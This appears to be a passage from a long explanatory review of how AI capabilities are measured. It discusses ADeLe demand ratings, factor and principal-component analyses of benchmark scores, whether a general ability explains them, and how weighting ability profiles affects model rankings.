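Their main predictor is a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are pooled. It learns from data how to combine the 18 ratings and the unguessability figure, which are its only inputs. They trained one forest for each model and compared it with two predictors that use the words of the question. One is a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a small language model trained to predict success directly.

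The scores below give the chance that a predictor rates a question the model solved higher than one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Each score is an average over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| Questions predicted | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
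| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones, which matter more for forecasting. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the language model.

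The predictions hold up less well for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the score falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. The largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71, is for o1, the strongest model tested. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible because o1 solved 84% of the questions, leaving few failures to learn from.

Much of the predictive power also has little to do with the cognitive scales. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability (how unusual, how long and how hard to guess a question is) scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. One that used every scale except these three scored 0.83 and 0.73, so the ability and knowledge scales clearly contribute.

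Prediction doesn't need all 19 figures either. With six of them, the scores were 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The other 13 may be largely redundant, or they may matter for kinds of problem that these benchmarks rarely contain.

### Model size and reasoning training

Larger models had higher abilities mainly on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds. Even a small model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed this improvement after training on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. The result for understanding other minds is the least certain because only about 300 questions tested that ability.

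Part of the difference may come from the token limits. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per question, while the others could write only 2,000, which may have cut some of their longer answers short.

If the pattern is real, a large ordinary model can know more than a small reasoning model but reason less well, so each will do better than the other on suitable problems. Models then stay in a single ranking only as long as developers increase size and reasoning together, as with computation and knowledge in Moravec's landscape.

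Increasing model size also had diminishing returns. In both model families that Zhou and colleagues compared, the largest model was only slightly more capable than the second-largest on nearly every scale. Llama's largest model had 405 billion parameters and its second-largest had 90 billion.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark meant to test one ability should include problems at many levels of that ability and demand little else. By this standard, many of the 20 benchmarks do badly. Questions from a Chinese civil service examination are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of demands to show whether one model is slightly or much better than another at such reasoning.

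The second verdict is less direct than the first, because none of the 18 scales is about time. But the general warning seems right. If a model scores 70% on logic benchmarks and 50% on social ones, we can't conclude that it is better at logic, because the logic questions may have been easier. AI papers usually build capability profiles from benchmark scores, so every comparison within those profiles has this problem.

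### Twenty-one models over time

An analysis published in August 2026 used ADeLe scores for 21 models to track how abilities have changed. It combined the 18 scales into 10 groups and recorded the best score so far in each. These scores rose in nearly straight lines, except possibly for attention, and no group had levelled off. The best models had passed level 5 in all ten groups.

The analysts added a baseline of 13- and 14-year-old pupils, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. They had no results for individual pupils, only the share who answered each question correctly. So they invented a pupil at the top 20% mark who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails the rest. Models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups where a comparison was possible.

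The invented pupil would exist only if pupils' results formed a perfect Guttman scale. Real pupils are less consistent, and one at the top 20% mark would miss some questions that 30% of the others got right. The baseline is therefore probably too high, and the models may have passed real pupils of that rank somewhat earlier.

Peter Romero and colleagues plan to tie the levels to the abilities of the whole world population. This would replace the rule of thumb about one person in 10 or 1,000 with measurements, but the extrapolation from the available test data is still fragile.

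A straight line on most of these scales is weak evidence of steady progress, because nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced. The exception is Volume, where each level represents roughly ten times as much human working time as the one below, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. This agrees with METR's trend.

Scores above level 5 are extrapolations, because no question is rated higher than 5. Suppose a model solves 90% of level 4 questions and 75% of level 5 questions. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% at level 6.0. If the model solves 80% of the level 5 questions instead, the curve reaches 50% at level 6.7. On the volume scale, that difference of 0.7 is a factor of five in working time. The actual fitting procedure also adds an assumed data point with no successes at level 20, which makes the curve fall eventually.

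All the questions are text, and the models had no tools, so the trends give no evidence about physical tasks such as folding laundry and little about computer work that takes many steps. The analysis also leaves out Claude models. Including them could only raise the best score at a given date, so the frontier may have been higher than the charts show.

### Several abilities at once

The fitting method ignores a problem's other demands unless one is higher than the demand it is measuring. Suppose question A has level 5 in logical reasoning and no more than 2 in anything else, while question B has level 5 on every scale. B is surely harder, but both count as level 5 questions when the method estimates a model's logical reasoning. If the battery contained more questions like B, every model would appear worse at logical reasoning. A model's estimated abilities therefore depend on which demands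 occur together in the questions, though not on which other models are tested. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between the scales can distort the results.

The scores are least accurate for models with uneven abilities. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its natural sciences ability is too low. But since formal sciences is the higher demand, the failure lowers the model's score there and doesn't count towards its natural sciences score. Both errors make the model's profile look more even than it is, even though the method is meant to reveal unevenness.

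One ability can also sometimes substitute for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person, where being good at recognising voices can make up for a poor view of the face. Similarly, a text problem might require the distance between two villages and supply documents from which a patient reader could calculate it. The problem would get high ratings for attention and quantitative reasoning, but a model that could recall the distance from its training would need neither. The ratings describe one way to reach the answer, probably the one a person would use, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read may have other ways.

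It is hard to tell from the published results how much this matters in practice. A predictor that adds up the weighted ratings lets a low demand on one scale offset a high demand on another. It scored 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. The random forest, which can also learn that one excessive demand is enough to cause failure, scored 0.84 and 0.75. So treating demands as interchangeable makes predictions a little less accurate on these benchmarks.

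### A list drawn from human psychology

The cognitive scales come from a list of 14 capabilities that researchers compiled from human psychology, AI and studies of animals. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven that suit text, divided some of them further, and added the knowledge scales. They left out working memory and processing speed, which matter in human testing but reveal little about machines. They also say that any such list reflects a culture, partly because they want people to understand it.

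That is a reasonable aim, but the scales could miss an ability that has no human name. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed to write exactly 269 words. Most people can count words, so a rater following the rubrics would probably give the task low levels on every scale except perhaps volume, and the predictor would forecast success. The same would happen with any problem that is easy for people and hard for machines, because the levels reflect how hard problems are for people, so using 18 scales instead of one doesn't avoid Moravec's paradox.

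If models consistently solve one group of problems but fail another group with the same ratings, the list of demands is missing something that matters. Instead of starting with a list, researchers can search the models' results statistically for separate abilities, but they then have to work out what each ability is.

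## Testing how many dimensions the results need

A statistical search for separate abilities starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If capability has one dimension, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on the others. If it has several, the benchmarks should form groups, perhaps one for images and another for programming, with scores more closely related within each group than between groups.

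### From correlations to components

Analysts first rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every benchmark counts equally. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. *Principal component analysis* uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, under the same limit on the weights. There are as many components as benchmarks, and their variances add up to the number of benchmarks.

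Suppose three benchmarks, in mathematics, science and visual puzzles, each have a correlation of 0.7 with the other two. The first component gives each benchmark a weight of 0.58 and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, which is 80% of the total of 3. The other two components have a variance of 0.3 each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would have a variance of 1, or 33% of the total.

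Now suppose mathematics and science have a correlation of 0.8, but visual puzzles have a correlation of only 0.1 with each. The components then have variances of 1.82, 0.98 and 0.20. The first consists mostly of mathematics and science, and the second mostly of visual puzzles.

Some of this variance would arise by chance, because even unrelated columns correlate a little when there are few models. *Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, estimates how much. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which destroys any relation between the columns, and recalculates the components. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst keeps a component of the original table only if its variance is higher than that of the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables. Some versions use random numbers instead of shuffled scores.

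With 20 models and three benchmarks, the threshold is roughly 1.7 for the first component and 1.2 for the second. Parallel analysis would therefore keep only the first component in the example, even though scores on visual puzzles are almost uncorrelated with scores on the other two benchmarks. A single unusual benchmark can't establish a dimension, because a separate ability and a quirk of that benchmark would produce the same pattern of scores.

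Suppose we add a fourth benchmark that also tests vision and has a correlation of 0.8 with the visual puzzles and 0.1 with each of mathematics and science. The components' variances are now 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled a real table of 22 models and four benchmarks and got thresholds of 1.81 and 1.30 for the first two components. Both variances exceed these thresholds, so the results now need two dimensions instead of one, although the models are the same.

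Many studies use *factor analysis* instead, which assumes that each score combines one or more shared factors with a part specific to that benchmark. In the first example, where every correlation is 0.7, a single factor explains all the correlations. It accounts for 100% of the shared variance but 70% of the total variance, because the other 30% is specific to individual benchmarks. The first principal component of the same table accounts for 80% of the total variance. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if they measure the same quantity.

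### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed how 29 models from the time of GPT-3 performed on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using a method that balances fit against simplicity. The factors were comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word in ordinary text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, which they attribute to the small sample.

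Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. If the training caused both differences, it moved models up one scale and down another. But the second scale exists only because the tasks included several direct tests of text prediction. Language models first learn to predict text, though people don't usually need them to do it.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of which were slight variations of one another. After removing models with nearly identical results or similar names, they had 591 models with scores on 12 tests. They found one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The general factor in human intelligence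 tests usually accounts for 40% to 50%. The models' figure may be inflated because several of the 12 tests were sections of the same multiple-choice exam, and a shared format alone tends to make tests correlate.

Newer data also contain a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance and was again the only one kept. Epoch AI reports a simpler figure, a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Correlations were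 nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields as between those from the same field.

Other analyses keep more dimensions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance, but up to three pass parallel analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) breaks broad abilities such as reasoning and language understanding into finer skills. According to Zhu, it finds eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, partly because it uses Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with a variance above 1. In small samples, that rule keeps too many components because several will exceed 1 by chance. In one of Krakauer's tables, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep it, but parallel analysis would reject it because the threshold from shuffled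 data was 1.92.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applies principal component analysis to the ECI's data. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is borderline in parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights to those of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Each developer's models seem to be better than the other's at a different kind of work. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, cite this result and accept that one number can't fully describe capability.

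### Testing a structure chosen in advance

These studies inferred the number of factors from the data. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, researchers instead specify several possible structures and compare how well each reproduces the correlations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks.

They preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 at predicting answers they had left out of the fitting, where 0.5 is chance. A general factor alone scored 0.90. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, also scored 0.95, but they reproduced the correlations worst because they can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. A more flexible structure, with correlations between the benchmark factors, reproduced the correlations slightly better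 than the preferred one but scored only 0.77 on the held-out answers, which suggests it was fitting noise.

The benchmark factors are hard to interpret as abilities. The flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, and every structure left some associations between questions unexplained. So the general factor in these data is more than an artefact of averaging, but what remains after removing it doesn't divide neatly into the abilities the benchmarks are named after.

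*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, extends item response theory by estimating more than one ability for each model. It uses 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without using information about what the benchmarks were meant to measure. Some benchmarks turned out to be in the wrong category. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias usually counted as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety.

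The safety dimension is weak evidence against a single ranking of problems by difficulty. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and many of them test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that writes a phishing email on request fails such a test, but not because the problem was too hard for it. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

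BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes an AI model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But this doesn't show that two dimensions are necessary, because a one-dimensional model that gives each question its own difficulty would probably also beat the simple method.

### Weak and strong models in the same table

The number of dimensions the results need may depend most on how much the models differ in overall strength. In the example with four benchmarks, two abilities were nearly independent. If the tester adds older models that are worse at everything, the correlation within each pair of benchmarks might rise from 0.8 to 0.96, and the correlation between the pairs from 0.1 to 0.8.

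| Component | Variance, recent models only | Variance, with older models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The first component now accounts for 89% of the variance, and the second falls far below the threshold. But among models of the same age, mathematical and visual abilities are as separate as before.

Epoch AI gives an example of this effect. Scores on a benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can diverge from other benchmark results much more than METR's time horizons can, which cover models from 2019 onward.

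Analysts can correct for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop includes zero. Parallel analysis still kept one factor in both cases, so among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the others.

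Those models can still differ in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) concludes that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. But removing it doesn't show why a bigger model may be better at most things, since size could strengthen one general ability or many separate ones.

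Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from the period after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This would fit with developers starting to specialise. But with four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence of a decline. Krakauer calls the change in the last period descriptive, since four models are too few for parallel analysis. The earlier decline is better supported, though the samples are still very small. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%.

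The way researchers handle missing scores can also change the result. Burnham filled the gaps in the ECI data using the five most similar models, which could hide a model's unusual strengths. Zhu kept only complete rows, which reduced the sample from 421 configurations to 96 and limited it to models that somebody had chosen to test on everything. Scoring methods can change the result too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found an interpretable structure in one leaderboard's raw scores, but a different and less clear one after correcting them for guessing.

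### How a second dimension can fail the test

Parallel analysis may keep only one component even if there is more than one ability, because a very large first component leaves little variance for the others. In Zhu's table, the first component takes 9.53 of the total of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. To be kept, the second component had to reach 1.57, nearly two thirds of the remainder, but it reached only 0.91.

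Krakauer's five-benchmark table is a more extreme case. The first component had a variance of 4.50 out of 5, and the threshold for the second was 1.48. Only about 0.5 was left, so no second component could have reached that threshold, whatever the models' abilities were. The result therefore shows little more than that the general component isn't noise.

Prediction is a more sensitive test. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, focusing on four benchmarks that imitate paid work or require several steps with software tools. For these four, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared on average across the other eight benchmarks. When decision trees replaced linear methods, the average predicted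 better than the three factors, although the trees were less accurate overall. So the results probably contain more than one dimension, but a single number captures most of what these benchmarks measure.

Some apparent evidence for further dimensions is an artefact of the arithmetic. After removing the first component from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between them were negative. Krakauer interpreted this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The exceptions are more informative, because competition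 mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests two weak groups of skills, though the table has only 19 models.

### One ability, or many that rise together

Burnham describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look almost the same in both worlds.

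Burnham considers the component that separates Claude models weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and tasks with many steps, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because training on that data could also improve performance elsewhere.

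Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a general intelligence, which he called *g*. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson replied that many small abilities could produce the same pattern without *g*. If each test draws on a large number of these abilities, any two tests will share some, and their results will correlate.

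Suppose there are 100 small, equally important abilities that vary independently across models. Each test uses 80 of them, chosen at random, and a model's score is the sum of its abilities on those 80. Any two tests share 64 abilities on average, so their scores have a correlation of about 64/80 = 0.8. With 12 such tests, the first component accounts for about (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12 = 82% of the variance. Zhu's 12 real benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, and their first component accounts for 79% of the variance. So 100 independent abilities can produce almost exactly the pattern that people take as evidence of a single ability.

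If each test used only 50 of the abilities, the correlation would be 0.5 and the first component would account for 54%, which is closer to the results for people.

Krakauer separates the statistical question of whether test scores have a large common component from the question of whether that component corresponds to a single cause. In Thomson's theory, the scores do have a large common component, but it does not correspond to a single cause.

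Thomson's explanation also differs from Burnham's contingent world, where the tests may have nothing in common and the scores correlate because the same developers improve everything at once. In Thomson's theory, the scores can correlate even if the abilities are completely independent, because the tests overlap.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What improves after training on one skill |
|---|---|---|
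| One ability (Spearman, "deep") | Every problem uses it | Everything, if the training strengthens the shared ability |
| Overlapping abilities (Thomson) | Problems share many small abilities | Problems that use the same small abilities |
| Parallel development ("contingent") | Developers improve separate abilities together | Only that skill |

The explanations lead to different predictions about problems that nobody has trained models to solve. If there is one ability, the ranking of models should also hold for those problems. If the abilities overlap, it should hold more closely the more a new problem resembles old ones. If developers are improving many separate abilities, the ranking covers only the abilities they have chosen to improve, and it may stop holding when a developer changes priorities.

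### An experiment on transfer

All three explanations predict positive correlations between finished models, so measuring more of them won't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would start with several copies of one model, train each copy on a different skill with the same amount of computation, and test all of them on a wide range of problems. One copy might practise geometry and another the rules of an invented language. The last column of the table gives the expected results.

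Separating Spearman's explanation from Thomson's would still be difficult. If geometry training also improved legal reasoning, the cause might be a general ability, or it might be a habit of checking each step, which both require. The test would need some problems that share as little as possible with the training. Failure to improve on those problems would be evidence against a single ability, but only if the training had improved many other things.

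The factor studies compare models that others built for their own purposes, so they can only approximate this experiment. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with model size, but the factor specific to instruction following did not. The instruction-following factor was much higher in models tuned to use a chat format, and their general factor was slightly lower. This suggests developers can raise one ability without raising the rest. But the people who tuned those models may also have differed in their data, skill or choice of base model.

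Burnham suggests an easier test: find an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on, and check whether its scores correlate with general capability. He notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. He adds that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

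Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test, though for a different purpose. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: completing a grid of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. We would expect this if both scores depended on a single ability. Few customers need a model that sorts cards, so the result is surprising if developers improve only the skills they work on.

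But when the models saw the pattern grids as images, their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the general average. Among the six models that had results on both, these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. This looks like the invented example at the start, where two visual benchmarks formed their own dimension.

With only ten models, neither correlation is precise. The 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, and the interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The researchers also switched off reasoning on the pattern grids for two models that were using up their output limits, and this could have weakened the correlation. All three tests are decades old, so the models' training data probably included a great deal about them. Testing a few dozen models of similar age and size on newly invented tasks would give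 a much clearer answer.

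## Reducing a profile of abilities to one number

Choosing between two AI models means ranking them, even if they have several separate abilities. Suppose model A scores 8 on one ability and 2 on another, while model B scores 5 on both. If the first ability has weight w, A's weighted average is 8w + 2(1 − w), and B's is always 5. A ranks higher only if w is more than one half. If w is 0.6, A leads 5.6 to 5, and if w is 0.4, it trails 4.4 to 5.

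A and B tie under equal weights, but only because a plain average lets A's high score offset its low one. The geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores) puts B ahead, 5 to 4.

The weights also depend on the units. If the second test were marked out of 100 instead of 10, A would have 8 and 20, B would have 5 and 50, and equal weights would put B far ahead. Rescaling each test by how much the models differ on it removes this problem, but the result then depends on which models are in the table. If the scores show only the order of the models on each ability, someone could also stretch the top of the first scale until A's 8 became a 20, which would put A ahead with the second test still marked out of 10.

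### Pairs that no weighting can reverse

A system C that scores 8 and 5 ranks above both A and B for any positive weights. C dominates them, meaning that it is at least as good as each of them on both abilities and better on one. Stretching the scales does not change this, because dominance depends only on the order of the systems on each ability.

The drawback is that dominance leaves A and B unranked. Dominance is what mathematicians call a *partial order*, a consistent ranking that doesn't cover every pair. Two unranked systems are not equal. If they were, any improvement to A would put it ahead of B, but raising A's second score from 2 to 3 still leaves the pair unranked.

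Unranked pairs become more common as the list of abilities grows. If two systems' scores are independent and never tie, one system leads on every ability half of the time with two abilities, about 6% of the time with five, and less than once in 100,000 pairs with 18, the number of scales in ADeLe. Real models' scores are far from independent, which makes a lead on every ability more likely. But even if the stronger of two models had a 90% chance of leading on each of 18 scales, independently, it would lead on all of them only 15% of the time.

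People can rank more pairs if they agree roughly on the weights. If everyone gives the first ability between 55% and 80% of the weight, A ranks above B for all of them, although they would still disagree about the size of A's lead.

### Is every weighting arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no weighting is correct. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of sorting them into kinds or deciding how much each kind counts is arbitrary. Someone could choose a list and a set of weights and calculate a system's intelligence as 3.56, but an equally plausible choice would give a very different figure. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one such choice, and its weights depend on the reference machine.

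Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the usual lists favour humans. People can't sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of π in their heads, and they rarely count this against their own general intelligence.

Their argument builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls current chatbots *savant systems* because they combine extreme abilities with deficits that most adults don't have. For example, they can write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts. Schneider thinks AI could become superintelligent without first matching a normal human, contrary to what many people expect, because developers would have to make a system worse at some things to give it a human profile.

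Suppose a typical person scores 5 on both abilities, and successive AI systems score (1, 1), (8, 2) and (9, 6). The person dominates the first system, and the third dominates the person. The second is better than the person at one ability and worse at the other, so neither ranks above the other. None of the three systems resembles a human. Human level would be a point that AI passes on the way up if there were a single scale, but in a partial order it is a wide region where AI can stay for a long time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from brains.

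Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is weaker for comparing AI models with each other. They say that a single scale loses more information when abilities are more weakly correlated. Among AI models, however, benchmark scores are strongly correlated, and one general factor often accounts for around three quarters of the variation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that this evidence covers only the abilities people have chosen to test.

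They also concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Every reasonable weighting gives the same result here, even though humans don't dominate a chess program, which beats them at chess. The claim that a rival weighting always gives a very different answer is therefore too strong. It is most convincing for systems whose strengths roughly balance, such as A and B.

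### "Smarter than humans"

Kelly (2017), in the *WIRED* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic.

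Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow, because "smarter than humans" can mean better than humans at everything humans do, which is a claim about many dimensions. Kelly relies on this meaning when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". If the idea of such an entity were meaningless, his prediction would be meaningless too.

He predicts this because engineers always face trade-offs, so an all-purpose mind can't do each job as well as a specialised one. Suppose a developer has 10 points to divide between two abilities. The developer can build a system with scores of (8, 2) or (5, 5), but not (8, 5). With 20 points, the developer can build (10, 10), which is better at both abilities than any of these. Trade-offs limit what is possible with given resources, and the resources going into AI have grown enormously. An all-purpose system could also be worse than a specialised machine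 at every task and still be better than people at all of them.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is a parody that applies this kind of reasoning to size. It appeared a few weeks before Kelly's essay, so it is not a reply to him. It claims to have at least seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans, one of which is that largeness has no single metric. A lamp post, for instance, is taller than a person but much thinner. A container ship is still plainly larger than a person, and nobody has to decide how to weight height against width to see it. Yet by Kelly's logic, "larger than a human" would be meaningless.

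Max Tegmark co-wrote the parody but also rejects measuring all machines by a single IQ. These positions are compatible because he defines human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, which requires no total score.

The comparison with size is limited because there are only a few ways to measure how large something is, while the list of possible goals is endless, so a critic can always add one at which people still do better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this by requiring a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Someone must still decide which domains are of interest, but that is a much smaller judgement than giving every domain an exact weight.

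### Weights for a stated purpose

Weights are justified when they reflect the mix of tasks in a particular use. Suppose system A completes 80% of programming tasks and 20% of writing tasks, while system B completes 50% of each. At a company where 70% of the tasks are programming and 30% are writing, A would complete 62% of the work and B 50%, so the company should choose A. A company with the opposite mix should choose B, because A would complete only 38% of its work and B still 50%. A consumer price index similarly weights prices, such as those of bread and rent, by how much households spend on each.

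Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept rankings of this kind, because they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But they reject the claim that a ranking can hold for every purpose.

The purpose also determines how to combine the scores. If each job at the company consists of a programming task followed by a writing task, and success on the two is independent, A finishes 16% of the jobs and B 25%. A weighted average of the two success rates can't produce these figures, because it is always at least 20% for A and exactly 50% for B.

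In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that researchers use a list of cognitive abilities, people choosing a model for a job use a list of practical skills, and policymakers use data on how people use AI. A cognitive list has only ten to twenty main categories, but its scores may not show how useful a model is at work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be very long; the European ESCO database, for example, contains about 14,000 skills. Weights based on the economic value of tasks go out of date, and AI itself may speed this up by changing what the tasks are worth.

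### Reweighting a leaderboard

How much the weights matter in practice depends on how closely the scores agree. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the AI company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 models by their scores on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover following instructions, mixed reasoning tasks, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning about long stories, and exam questions in many subjects.

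They first estimated how many separate things the six scores measure, using a figure called *effective dimensionality*:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of one principal component. With six components, ED ranges from 1, when one component has all the variance, to 6, when they share it equally. Three benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair have components with variances of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so their ED is 9/5.94, or about 1.5. The leaderboard's ED was about 1.7, which shows that its six scores overlap heavily. ED is not a count of abilities, though, and a finer breakdown of the tests gave a higher figure. The mixed reasoning tasks and the exam questions had a rank correlation of 0.96, so an equal weighting nearly counts the same thing twice.

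Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible set equally likely. In 38% of the draws, a different model came first than under equal weights, and 23 models came first at least once. The winner changed in 12% of the draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they were very uneven. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

The top of the table is therefore fragile, though most of the order is stable. Removing the exam questions moved the leader to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and about 97% of pairs of models kept their order. Keeping only the benchmarks for instructions, mathematics and stories left about 92% of pairs in the same order but only five of the original top ten. With thousands of models, many of them variants of one another, small differences can decide first place, and the 38%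 includes every change of winner, however small the gap. A model ranked 441st out of 4,576 is still in the top tenth.

The choice of weights may matter most among the best models. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated ED for groups of 500. It was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that developers train the strongest models in more varied ways, with some focusing on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions. Grouping models by total score exaggerates such differences, because two models with equal totals can differ only by being better at different things. But this applies to every group, so it doesn't readily explain why ED rises among the strongest models.

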